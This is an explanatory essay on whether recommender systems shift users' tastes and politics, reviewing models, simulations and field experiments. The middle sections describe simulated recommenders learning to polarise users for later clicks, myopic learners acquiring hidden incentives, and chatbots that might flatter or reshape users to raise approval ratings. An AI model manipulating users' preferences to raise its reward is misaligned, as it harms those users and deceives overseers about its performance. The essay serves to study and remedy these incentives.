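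The model assumes that users remember their original opinion well enough to notice a change, and that they keep being drawn back toward it. Because of the second assumption, much of the platform's influence in the model fades once a person stops clicking. A study could test this by asking people to stop using a feed and measuring their opinions for some months afterwards. If their opinions stayed where the feed had moved them, clicking less would prevent further drift but not reverse earlier drift.

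### Mistaken estimates of taste

People's behaviour could change in the same ways if they were only discovering their tastes, without the tastes themselves changing. In *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) assume that a consumer's true tastes are fixed but that she can only estimate them. After each experience, she compares her enjoyment with what she expected and revises her estimates. The provider decides what she experiences and in what combinations.

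The combination of features in a song affects what a listener learns about her tastes, because she can't always tell which part of an experience she enjoyed. Suppose she expects to like the banjo two points more than she does, and the fiddle two points less. A song with equal amounts of both will please her exactly as much as she expected, because the errors cancel out. She could hear a thousand such songs without discovering either error, but hearing a solo on each instrument would begin to correct both. A provider who knew her errors could keep selling her songs that never reveal them.

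Providers can slow a listener's learning about her own tastes, even without knowing which instruments she misjudges, by offering more of the combinations she has already heard most often. Della Lena and colleagues equate this with the popularity bias of many recommenders. Breaking up the usual combinations speeds her learning. Songs that are better than she expected can also mislead her. If she underrates the fiddle and often hears it with an instrument she already overrates, she may credit both and overrate the second instrument even more.

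Unlike models of changing taste, this account predicts that two people with the same true tastes should end up liking the same things once they have had enough varied experience, whatever order it came in. If an experiment randomly varied which genre people heard first, and their ratings still depended on which genre came first after they knew all the genres well, exposure would have shaped their tastes and not just revealed them. The model also assumes that consumers remember all their past experiences and that their enjoyment doesn't fade with repetition. Both assumptions are doubtful for music.

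Samsun Knight argues in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* (2026) that platforms mistakenly treat tastes they helped to form as fixed. The essay summarises his paper *Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste*, published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* the same year. He assumes that enjoyment of a style follows an inverted U, rising as the style becomes familiar and falling once people have had too much of it. Low engagement can therefore mean that the music is bad, that listeners haven't heard enough of it yet, or that they have heard it too often.

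Suppose a listener would rate a favourite song 8 out of 10 after a rest but only 5 when the service plays it every day, and always rates a duller song 5. A service that alternates between the two plays the favourite too often for its rating to recover, so it predicts 5 for each and is right every time. It gets no evidence that a rest would bring the favourite back to 8. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium, because the predictions are accurate only as long as the service keeps behaving as it does. High accuracy therefore does not prove that the service has modelled the listener's preferences correctly.

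Even a platform that understands familiarity can miss the benefit of recommending an unfamiliar genre if its time horizon is short. Platforms usually test changes for weeks or months, but people can take years to appreciate such a genre. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes simulations in which a moderate amount of prediction error made users better off over time, because the mistakes introduced them to new styles and gave them a rest from old ones. Too much error made them worse off again.

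Knight illustrates the argument with hip-hop, which began at parties in the Bronx in the 1970s and took decades to become America's top-selling genre. He suggests that an algorithm testing it on disco and funk listeners would have dropped it. That is plausible for a system that tests music on one broad audience. A personalised system might have detected that some listeners in the Bronx loved hip-hop immediately and kept playing it to them, though the music might never have reached anyone else.

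The theory would be in doubt if repeated exposure didn't make people like unfamiliar styles more, or if listeners with very accurate recommendations tired of their favourites no faster than other listeners did. Dolan suggests comparing highly personalised services with ones that offer more random or human-chosen music, and checking streaming records to see whether listeners tired of their favourites faster after a service adopted targeted recommendations. Using historical records would be cheaper than running an experiment for several years, but catalogues, prices and audiences changed over the same period, so a randomised comparison would be more convincing.

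## When a system gains by changing its users

In the feedback loops described so far, a service changes Juan's taste only as a by-product of playing what he already likes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a service can also gain from changing its users. If its software is rewarded for clicks over a long period, it may score higher by making users easier to satisfy than by satisfying them as they are. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* claims that such algorithms will learn to manipulate people "to make them more predictable in their clicking behaviour". His 2019 book *Human Compatible* makes the same claim. It also says that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, and lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, in a passage quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum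 post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*.

The argument has three premises:

1. Recommendations can change preferences, and some preferences lead to more clicks than others.
2. The system's objective counts later responses as well as the next one.
3. Training can find the strategy.

Software can change its users' preferences without anyone at the company intending it, and without having any concept of a preference. It only has to learn that certain sequences of items get more clicks in total.

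Such a system gains from users who click more, perhaps because their interests are strong or because the catalogue has plenty of what they like. Predictability helps mainly by making it easier to choose the right item, and the system gains nothing from a perfectly predictable user who never clicks.

### Three rounds of clicks

Suppose a user clicks on moderate items with probability 0.5 and on extreme ones with probability 0.3. Seeing one extreme item permanently raises the user's probability of clicking on extreme items to 0.8. The system makes three recommendations.

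| Plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate every time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Extreme every time | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Moderate once, then extreme | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

A myopic system recommends the moderate item, because 0.5 expected clicks is more than 0.3. A system that counts all three rounds starts with the extreme item, giving up 0.2 expected clicks now to gain 0.6 later. A system that counts only two rounds would make the same choice, since starting with the extreme item would total 1.1 expected clicks, compared with 1.0 for the moderate item.

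One item rarely changes anybody this much. If each extreme item had only a chance of changing the user, that chance would have to be about 48% for three extreme items to beat three moderate ones. Over 100 rounds, a chance of just over 1% would be enough, provided the change lasted. A system that counts more rounds can therefore gain from a weaker influence on its users.

Now suppose the user's initial probability of clicking on an extreme item is 0.55. The myopic system recommends it because 0.55 is more than 0.5, and the user changes in the same way. The system causes this shift by accident, since it counts only the next click.

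We can tell the cases apart by asking what each system would do if recommendations had no effect on preferences. The planning system in the first case would switch to moderate items, because three extreme ones would get only 0.9 clicks. The myopic system in the second case would make the same recommendations as before. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses this comparison to define user tampering. A system exploits user tampering if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences. The definition doesn't settle whether the change in preferences is bad, since the "extreme" items could be something harmless, such as operas.

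### A simulated recommender that polarises first

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether software would find such a strategy by itself. They used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns which actions lead to the highest total. Their program recommended 30 political articles in a row to a simulated user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. In the simulation, seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's, up to a limit of 75%. This rule was loosely based on studies of social media.

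With left-wing users, the program learned a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it recommended mostly left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter, it recommended mainly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it collected clicks on left-wing articles from users who were now further left. With right-wing users, it did the reverse. It mostly showed centrists what they already liked, because the rule gave it no way to polarise them. The same stages appeared with partisan users who had not been part of the program's training.

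A much cruder recommender got a similar number of clicks. It picked the first ten articles at random, then stayed with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that the program converged on tampering even though safer strategies got about as many clicks. But they acknowledge that the crude recommender also polarised partisan users somewhat, since about three of ten random articles come from the opposing side. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many clicks a system could get without polarising anybody.

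The experiment used simple Q-learning because it provably converges on the best strategy. The neural-network versions that companies use might have settled on a good, safe strategy even if tampering earned more reward. So the experiment is good evidence that tampering was the best strategy in this simulated world, but weaker evidence that a platform's training would discover it.

### Why myopia is hard to guarantee

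The obvious remedy is to make the system myopic. In the first version of the three-round example, that would have left the user's preferences alone. But a myopic system also gains nothing by introducing a style of music that takes months to enjoy. The remedy may also fail, because a system designed to be myopic can still act as though it took the future into account.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses a small game to show that training can make learners favor future rewards that their objectives ignore. In each round, the learner either cooperates or defects. Defecting earns an extra half point immediately but lowers the next round's score by a full point. A learner that counts only the current round should always defect, and ordinary learners did. Adding population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly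 replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, led many of them to cooperate, although each one's objective still counted only the current round. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better in later rounds, so they were copied.

Krueger and colleagues call the incentive "hidden" when a learner behaves as if it weren't there, and "revealed" when training can pick it up. Population-based training can reveal one, and so can Q-learning. In three runs out of five, a Q-learning program set to consider only a single round still cooperated 80–90% of the time. Its current action usually matched its previous one, so it credited cooperation with points that its earlier cooperation had earned.

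They also built a simulated news recommender, scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. They assumed that users became more interested in whatever topic they saw, and visited more often if they got articles they liked. Adding population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also moved faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and a system scored on accuracy can gain by losing users who are hard to predict. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a system has to be fairly good at its ordinary task before it can benefit from changing its users.

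Companies' own testing resembles population-based training. If engineers try several versions of a myopic ranker and keep the one that brings the most people back after a month, they are selecting for results over a month, even though the ranker's formula covers a shorter period. Meta's search for weights on live traffic works this way and can take more than a month. Such a test would favour a version that changes its users only if the change improved the measured result before the test ended. There is no direct evidence that this has happened.

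As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that any change a learner caused would benefit another learner instead. This mostly worked in the game but not in the news simulation. On a platform, this method would mean rotating groups of users between competing rankers.

### Estimating a shift and penalising it

Myopia also doesn't prevent accidental shifts in users' preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, propose that before releasing a new recommender, companies forecast how it would change its users and then train it to avoid the worst changes.

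The forecast needs only records that platforms already have: the lists of items each user saw and the item the user picked from each list. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates the user's preferences at the next step. A fixed formula converts those preferences into a probability of choosing each item on the next list, and training adjusts the network until the probabilities fit what people chose. To forecast the effect of a recommender that no one has used yet, the researchers generate a list with it, sample a choice from the model, add both to the history and repeat. The network's estimates at each step show how the user's preferences would be expected to change.

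No platform has a record of people's true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, and users valued an item more the closer its direction was to their preference. Preferences started at around 130 degrees. Following a model from economics, users shifted towards preferences that would suit what they expected to see, while giving some weight to the preferences they already had. Users with preferences near 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The network learned from 7,500 histories of ten steps each.

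A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-run engagement moved users' preferences far from where they began and concentrated them in one region. A myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree. When users saw random lists, their preferences stayed more spread out and drifted towards a different region.

The next step was to decide which shifts to penalise. Carroll and colleagues don't try to say which preferences are good. They use two reference points that they trust not to be very harmful: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the same user would have developed with random lists. (Whether either is an acceptable baseline is an ethical question.) The new objective values each chosen item three times:

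Objective = value by current preferences + ν₁ × value by initial preferences + ν₂ × value by random-list preferences

All three terms had equal weight in the experiments, so a recommender loses points if it gets users to like things their earlier selves would have disliked. The table gives the average totals for recommenders trained and judged on the simulated users' true preferences.

| Items valued by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
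|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Random-list preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement, but its items had no value when judged by the users' initial preferences. The penalty largely fixed this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, though few companies would consider it so. The last recommender unsurprisingly has the highest sum, since it was trained to maximise it.

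Testing the method without access to true preferences is more informative, because a real platform would not have them. The penalised long-horizon recommender, trained entirely on the learned user model, achieved a true sum of 15.52, nearly as good as 16.05. The user model was less reliable for estimating harm. Its estimate of an unpenalised recommender's sum was 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. A company using the model would have correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one but badly underestimated the damage the unpenalised one did. One possible reason is that a recommender with such strong effects produces histories unlike any in the training data.

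The method also depends on the formula that links preferences to choices. The estimates held up when the researchers deliberately used a somewhat wrong formula, but the simulation left out the way real people's preferences change with their beliefs about the world. Carroll and colleagues say that they designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that this will not happen in every real setting.

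### Leaving the change out of the score

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove a system's incentive to change its users. Their method counts all of an action's effects on later rewards except those that come from changing something designers don't want the system to use, such as a user's preferences.

The paper's example is a software agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. Under the new objective, the agent values the short route as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. It still takes the short route if the person falls in by accident, so it can respond to a change but has no reason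 to cause one.

In the three-round example, the method would score every round by the user's original preferences. Three extreme items would then be worth 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 clicks, less than the 1.5 for moderate items, so the system would not try to change the user's preferences. If the initial probability of clicking an extreme item is 0.55, however, three extreme items are worth 1.65 clicks, so the system recommends them and the user's preferences still change.

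Carroll's penalty produces the same two results if initial preferences are the only baseline and have equal weight. The extreme plan scores 1.9 + 0.9 = 2.8 against 3.0 in the first case, and 2.15 + 1.65 = 3.8 against 3.0 in the second. Neither remedy stops a shift that starts with something the user already prefers. A direct limit on the size of the shift could. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far preferences may move from a baseline, both in a single step and in total.

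Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in Krueger's news simulation. It slowed the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. It didn't stop the drift, because the simulated users became more interested in anything they saw, so even random recommendations moved them a little. Removing the incentive is enough only if people's preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call "stable", meaning that undirected influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, because they already withstand competing pressures. But the approach would fail, they add, if the content a user finds most interesting happened to be the content that would radicalise them.

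The method needs an estimate of how preferences would have developed otherwise. Beyond a single step, experiments generally can't provide one without further assumptions. The simplest assumption is that preferences stay as they are. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that a system built on this assumption would serve people badly when their preferences change on their own. Someone who became interested in politics would keep getting few political articles, because the system would still be using their old preferences.

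### How well the premises fit real platforms

Some platforms train recommenders on users' later responses. In a test on 40 million users of a video service, *RecoMind* (2025) compares a recommender trained on whole sessions with one optimized only for the next step. Training on whole sessions increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) applies a similar objective at the stage where the system selects candidate items. Pinterest has tested a longer period. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test, with about 12 million users in each group, of ranking that took into account whether people would return to their saved images up to a week later. Clicks on these return visits rose by 0.95% to 1.42%.

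So the second premise holds for some systems, but only over minutes or days. A system that counts only one session could learn to exploit changes within that session, such as a growing appetite for short videos. It would gain nothing from a change in a user's politics that took a year, though a company that selected among its systems over longer periods might.

These results don't show that anybody's preferences changed. Viewing would also rise if the software had learned to vary the videos or hold back a favourite for later. Even a system that visibly gave up clicks now for more clicks later might only be learning about the user. It might estimate a 0.3 chance of a click on an extreme item when the true chance was already 0.8, then correct the estimate after recommending one. The record of clicks could be the same as in the three-round example, with no change in the user. *Unintended Consequences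 of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) gives this kind of explanation for feeds that stay different after a temporary intervention.

The third premise is the hardest to assess. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users but doubts that current ones do. It argues that the gains from changing users would be too small to stand out from noise and from the much larger gains of showing people what they already like.

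Noise is less of an obstacle for a large platform than it seems. Suppose one item raises the chance of a click on each of the next 100 items from 50% to 50.1%. That adds 0.1 expected clicks to a total that varies by about five clicks either way, so nobody could detect it in one person. If users were otherwise alike, about 40,000 in each of two groups would usually be enough to detect it, and Pinterest's test had 300 times as many. But the system would also have to trace the gain to the right item among millions, and the item would be worth recommending only if showing it lost fewer than 0.1 clicks at the time. Matching current tastes is easier and raises clicks sooner, so I expect a system to exhaust those gains first. This fits Krueger's finding that only the more accurate recommenders caused extra shifts.

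The main objection to the experimental evidence is that it all comes from simulations whose designers built in the first two premises. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule that opposing articles polarise people, and Krueger and colleagues wrote the rule that exposure increases interest. Their results show what training can do if people respond in these ways and the system, or the process that selects it, benefits from later responses, but not how strongly real people respond. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

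*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that "theoretical analysis and simulations suggest" that recommenders manipulate users, and that the secrecy of social media companies prevents large-scale tests. *AI Regulation* (Russell, 2023), his spoken statement to the same hearing, stated as fact that the algorithms had learned to maximise clicks by manipulating users and polarising societies. The evidence supports the more cautious written version. A platform could test the claim by randomly assigning users to a long-horizon or a myopic recommender for several months and comparing how their tastes changed.

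### Chatbots trained on approval

The same argument applies to chatbots whose training rewards answers that people approve of. Krueger and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that wherever training uses human feedback, a system could improve its score by changing what people want. The strength of the incentive depends on whose approval counts and for how long. In the method that Russell described to the Senate, thousands of people ranked possible answers from ChatGPT. If those people judge single answers and never meet the system again, it gains little by changing them. The incentive is stronger if a company trains a chatbot on ratings from its own users over months of conversation, because persuading users to like its style or share its opinions may raise their later ratings. A chatbot can also earn approval by flattering people or agreeing with them, without changing their preferences, so high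 ratings alone wouldn't show whether preferences had changed. The limits in *Constructive Alignment* are meant for AI systems in general and could apply here, but a developer would first need a way to measure how far a user's preferences had moved and to estimate how they would have developed without the chatbot.

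## Experiments on whether tastes and opinions move

Simulations can't show whether real people's tastes and opinions move, or how far, so researchers have to run experiments. A convincing one has four features:

- Researchers assign people to different recommenders at random. If people chose for themselves, folk lovers might pick the service that plays the most folk.
- The measure of preference is separate from the feed, such as a survey or ratings of unlabelled songs.
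- The trial lasts long enough for a taste or opinion to form.
- Researchers measure again after removing the system, to see whether the change lasts without it.

None of the main experiments has all four. They also measured different things. Some recorded only behaviour, others asked about beliefs and opinions, and very few came close to measuring tastes or values.

### False ratings and the price of a song

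Many shops and music services show a predicted rating beside each item, so researchers can falsify the rating and see whether people value the item differently. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2018) asked people how much they would pay for digital songs. In the first of three experiments, they gave songs random ratings. In the second, they raised or lowered a real system's predictions. In the third, participants had to listen to a sample of each song before naming a price.

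The ratings influenced prices in all three experiments. The Carlson School of Management's summary, *How Virtual Recommendations Shape Your Music Preferences* (2015), put the effect at 10–15% per star. The researchers' later figure was almost 20%.

The third experiment is the most interesting because participants had less reason to rely on a rating after listening to the song. The ratings were in stars and the prices in cents, so participants weren't simply copying the number. The effect is also hard to remove. Adomavicius and colleagues describe a test of seven ways to display a rating, in which graphics biased people's own ratings less than numbers did, but no design eliminated the bias.

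These experiments measured only once how people rated items and what they would pay for them, so the ratings shown to participants may have changed their beliefs about the songs rather than their tastes. Researchers could check by telling participants that the ratings they saw were random, then asking again what they would pay.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video apps tried to persuade users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers it was late. For about a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the app raised these clips' ranking scores for a random tenth of its users, stopping for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* compares 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

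Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the reminders, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

The study attributes the lasting change to the app's recommendations rather than to a new taste or habit. The app had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The reminders gave it new evidence, and its recommendations changed. Over the next eight weeks, the share of videos about games in these users' feeds was 3.9% higher than in the control group's, and the share about books was 2.4% lower. The categories that gained most were generally those that celebrity fans already saw a lot of.

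Users also became more likely to watch the videos they were shown, in almost every category. The researchers attribute this to better video selection within each category. They can't fully rule out that the celebrities made people fonder of the app as a whole, but time spent on live streams, which the video-ranking system doesn't select, stayed the same.

Only 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the clips caused the whole difference in late-night use between the groups, use rose by 93% among the people who received one because of the campaign. That is a surprisingly large increase for a clip of under 30 seconds, and the researchers also call the effects unusually large, so it would be worth repeating the experiment on another app.

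The experiment measured behaviour and the contents of feeds, not tastes. It also shows that switching off the intervention is not enough for a follow-up. The service's profile of each user must also return to its earlier state, or researchers must measure taste somewhere the profile has no influence.

### Podcasts on Spotify

Spotify's best-known trial also included a follow-up, but its effects faded. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* describes the trial. For two weeks in 2019, Spotify put a row of ten podcasts near the top of the home screen for 852,937 subscribers who had never streamed a podcast on the service. For about half of them, a neural network chose the podcasts based on their music history. The others saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their age group, gender and country.

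Personalisation raised podcast streams per user by 28.9%. All of the increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Those who would have tried one anyway streamed slightly fewer podcasts.

The researchers measured the variety of each person's listening by its entropy, which is zero if all the streams are in one category and rises as they spread across more categories:

Entropy = −Σ share × ln(share)

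Someone who listens equally to comedy and news has an entropy of 0.69, while someone who listens to 90% comedy and 10% news has an entropy of 0.33. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower with personalised recommendations, but the study's measure of how much listeners differed from each other was 6% higher.

The two results are compatible. Suppose four people each split their listening evenly between comedy and news, because those are the popular categories. Personalisation then gives two of them only comedy and the other two only news. Each person's listening becomes narrower and the differences between people grow, though the totals for comedy and news stay the same.

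The entropy figure is hard to interpret because it depends on how podcasters label their shows. One show in the data had four category tags, so a person who streamed only that show would have an entropy of 1.39, twice that of someone who split their time evenly between a pure comedy show and a pure news show. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the fall came from people choosing shows with fewer tags.

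The variety of podcasts that people streamed from other parts of the app fell less, by 3.3%. Over the eleven weeks after the trial, the differences between the groups quickly shrank, and some disappeared.

This is evidence against a lasting change in taste, but only after limited exposure. The row of podcasts disappeared as soon as a person streamed or followed one, so many people saw it only briefly. The number of podcasts on the home screen also varied considerably in the following months, and a taste for podcasts may not show up in people's streams if the app rarely offers them any.

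Longer exposure has been studied less rigorously. According to the same paper, Anderson and colleagues (2020) found in Spotify's records that people listened to a wider range of music when they chose it themselves than when an algorithm did. Users who came to listen more widely over time did so by moving away from algorithmic recommendations. These records can't show whether algorithms narrow people's listening or people who want variety look for it themselves.

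Results from other field experiments on variety are mixed. Claussen and colleagues (2019) also found that personalisation made each person's choices narrower. Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found that introducing a recommender left individual variety the same or increased it, while people's choices became more alike. The results may differ partly because Spotify compared personal recommendations with a list of popular podcasts, whereas Lee and Hosanagar studied the introduction of a recommender. They also measured variety differently, with Spotify counting categories and Lee and Hosanagar counting sales of individual products.

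### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The best evidence that a live feed can move political opinions comes from an experiment on X. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks in summer 2023 on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. Before the experiment, 24% had been using the chronological feed and the rest the algorithmic one, so the researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off, though in different people.

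| Result after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that matter to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

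Switching on the algorithm made people more conservative in their opinions. They gave 4.7 points more priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable. On scales that combined several questions, the effects were between 0.08 and 0.12 standard deviations, which is small by convention.

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on these opinions, and too small a sample doesn't explain this. About three times as many participants started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one, so an effect of 0.12 standard deviations would have been easier to detect in the group that started on the algorithmic feed.

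Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other (affective polarisation).

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off mainly to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed about a fifth more conservative posts and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. By the end, these feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who later turned the algorithm off would therefore still see some of the content it had introduced.

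The averages in the table fit this explanation. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on gave answers close to those of people who had been using it all along. If the long-term users' answers had shifted the same way earlier, switching the algorithm off would leave those answers unchanged. But this comparison isn't randomised, because different kinds of people had chosen the two feeds.

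Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the experiment doesn't directly show that the change lasts. Chronological users were older and better educated on average, and had chosen to change X's default setting. The contrast remained after adjusting for age, education and other recorded differences, but an unrecorded difference, such as a desire for control, might explain some of it. The evidence about what feeds contained at the end comes from only 599 people. Researchers could test the explanation by having one group use the algorithm for seven weeks and then switch it off for another seven.

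The experiment used a survey to measure opinions, beliefs and priorities, and it also measured one behaviour, following accounts. Priorities are the closest to values, because they concern what matters most to a person. But someone may rank inflation higher only because the feed has convinced them that prices are rising faster, which is a change of belief. Most of the movement came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The result applies to X's feed as it was in 2023, and today's feed may have a different effect.

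### Facebook, Instagram and a copy of YouTube

Academics working with Meta during the 2020 US election ran three experiments that found no change in opinions. In one of them, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), the researchers gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. The political content in their feeds changed substantially and they used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

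In another experiment, Facebook removed all reshared posts from the feeds of some 23,000 people (Princeton SPIA, 2023). They saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but again their attitudes stayed the same. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports the third experiment, in which Facebook cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 participants. They saw more from the other side and less uncivil language. The researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

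All three experiments took something away from people who already used the platforms. They resemble the half of the X experiment in which people switched the algorithm off, and had the same result. If a feed has most of its influence early on, or works through accounts that people keep following, removing it later will have little effect. Juan might still like folk music after the service stopped recommending it. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how the feeds had affected people in earlier years, but good evidence that switching to a chronological feed for three months doesn't remedy polarisation.

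Liu and colleagues (2025) tested slanted recommendations in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a video site that looked like YouTube, with real YouTube videos, and ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. Some participants got recommendations that leaned towards one side of a political issue, and others got a balanced selection. The slant had little consistent effect on their opinions about policy. The results count against the idea that a few slanted videos are enough to change somebody's politics, but exposure was too brief to rule out a gradual effect.

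### Moving hostile posts up and down

The audit by Milli and her co-authors found that Twitter's engagement ranking favoured angry and hostile posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether such posts affect how people feel about their opponents. They changed the feeds of 1,256 X users without X's help. *Science* published the study in 2025.

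Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before it appeared. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party and support for political violence, and flagged any post with at least four. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. For a week, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

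The day after the study ended, participants rated their feelings towards people in the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change with roughly three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation. Most participants hadn't noticed any difference in their feeds, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

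The first effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees, and the second from 0.2 to 4.8. One group saw 91% fewer hostile posts and the other 23% more, yet their feelings changed by about the same amount. This could be chance, or adding a hostile post may have more effect than removing one.

In surveys the extension displayed while they scrolled, people shown fewer hostile posts also rated their anger about 5 points lower out of 100. After the experiment, there was no longer a detectable difference in reported emotions. The change in warmth towards opponents lasted at least until the next day, but the researchers did not check whether it lasted longer.

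Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They randomly assigned 9,386 people either to one of five alternative rankings or to a control group whose feeds were left unchanged. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension applied the rankings to people's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds. One ranking promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and a second also demoted insults and outrage. A third favoured posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties, a fourth favoured posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, and the last added news from reliable sources.

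Across the five rankings, an index of affective polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, whereas over recent decades it had widened by an average of 0.6 degrees a year. The ranking that also demoted insults and the one that added news each had a statistically significant effect on its own. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy towards opponents or support for political violence.

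The alternative rankings did not clearly reduce engagement. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook fell by 0.37 and on Reddit by 0.2. Participants shown these less polarising feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

Polarisation was one of ten outcomes the researchers had planned to examine, which made it more likely that at least one would show a positive result by chance. The final survey also had only 3,739 responses, although those who dropped out did not differ significantly from those who stayed. On the other hand, the extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants could still see the ordinary feeds on their phones. The effect might have been larger if the extension had covered phones too.

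### Risk scores and the weight people give to risk

Software that advises on decisions could change values more directly, by changing how much weight people give to one goal over another. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial must estimate the risk that the defendant will reoffend or miss court. The judge must also make a value judgement about how much risk to accept to avoid jailing someone who has not been convicted.

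Suppose judges release eight out of ten defendants whose risk they estimate at 30%. If a computer-generated score persuades them that these defendants' risk is 40%, it has changed their belief. If they still estimate the risk at 30% but now release only seven out of ten, the score has changed how they weigh risk.

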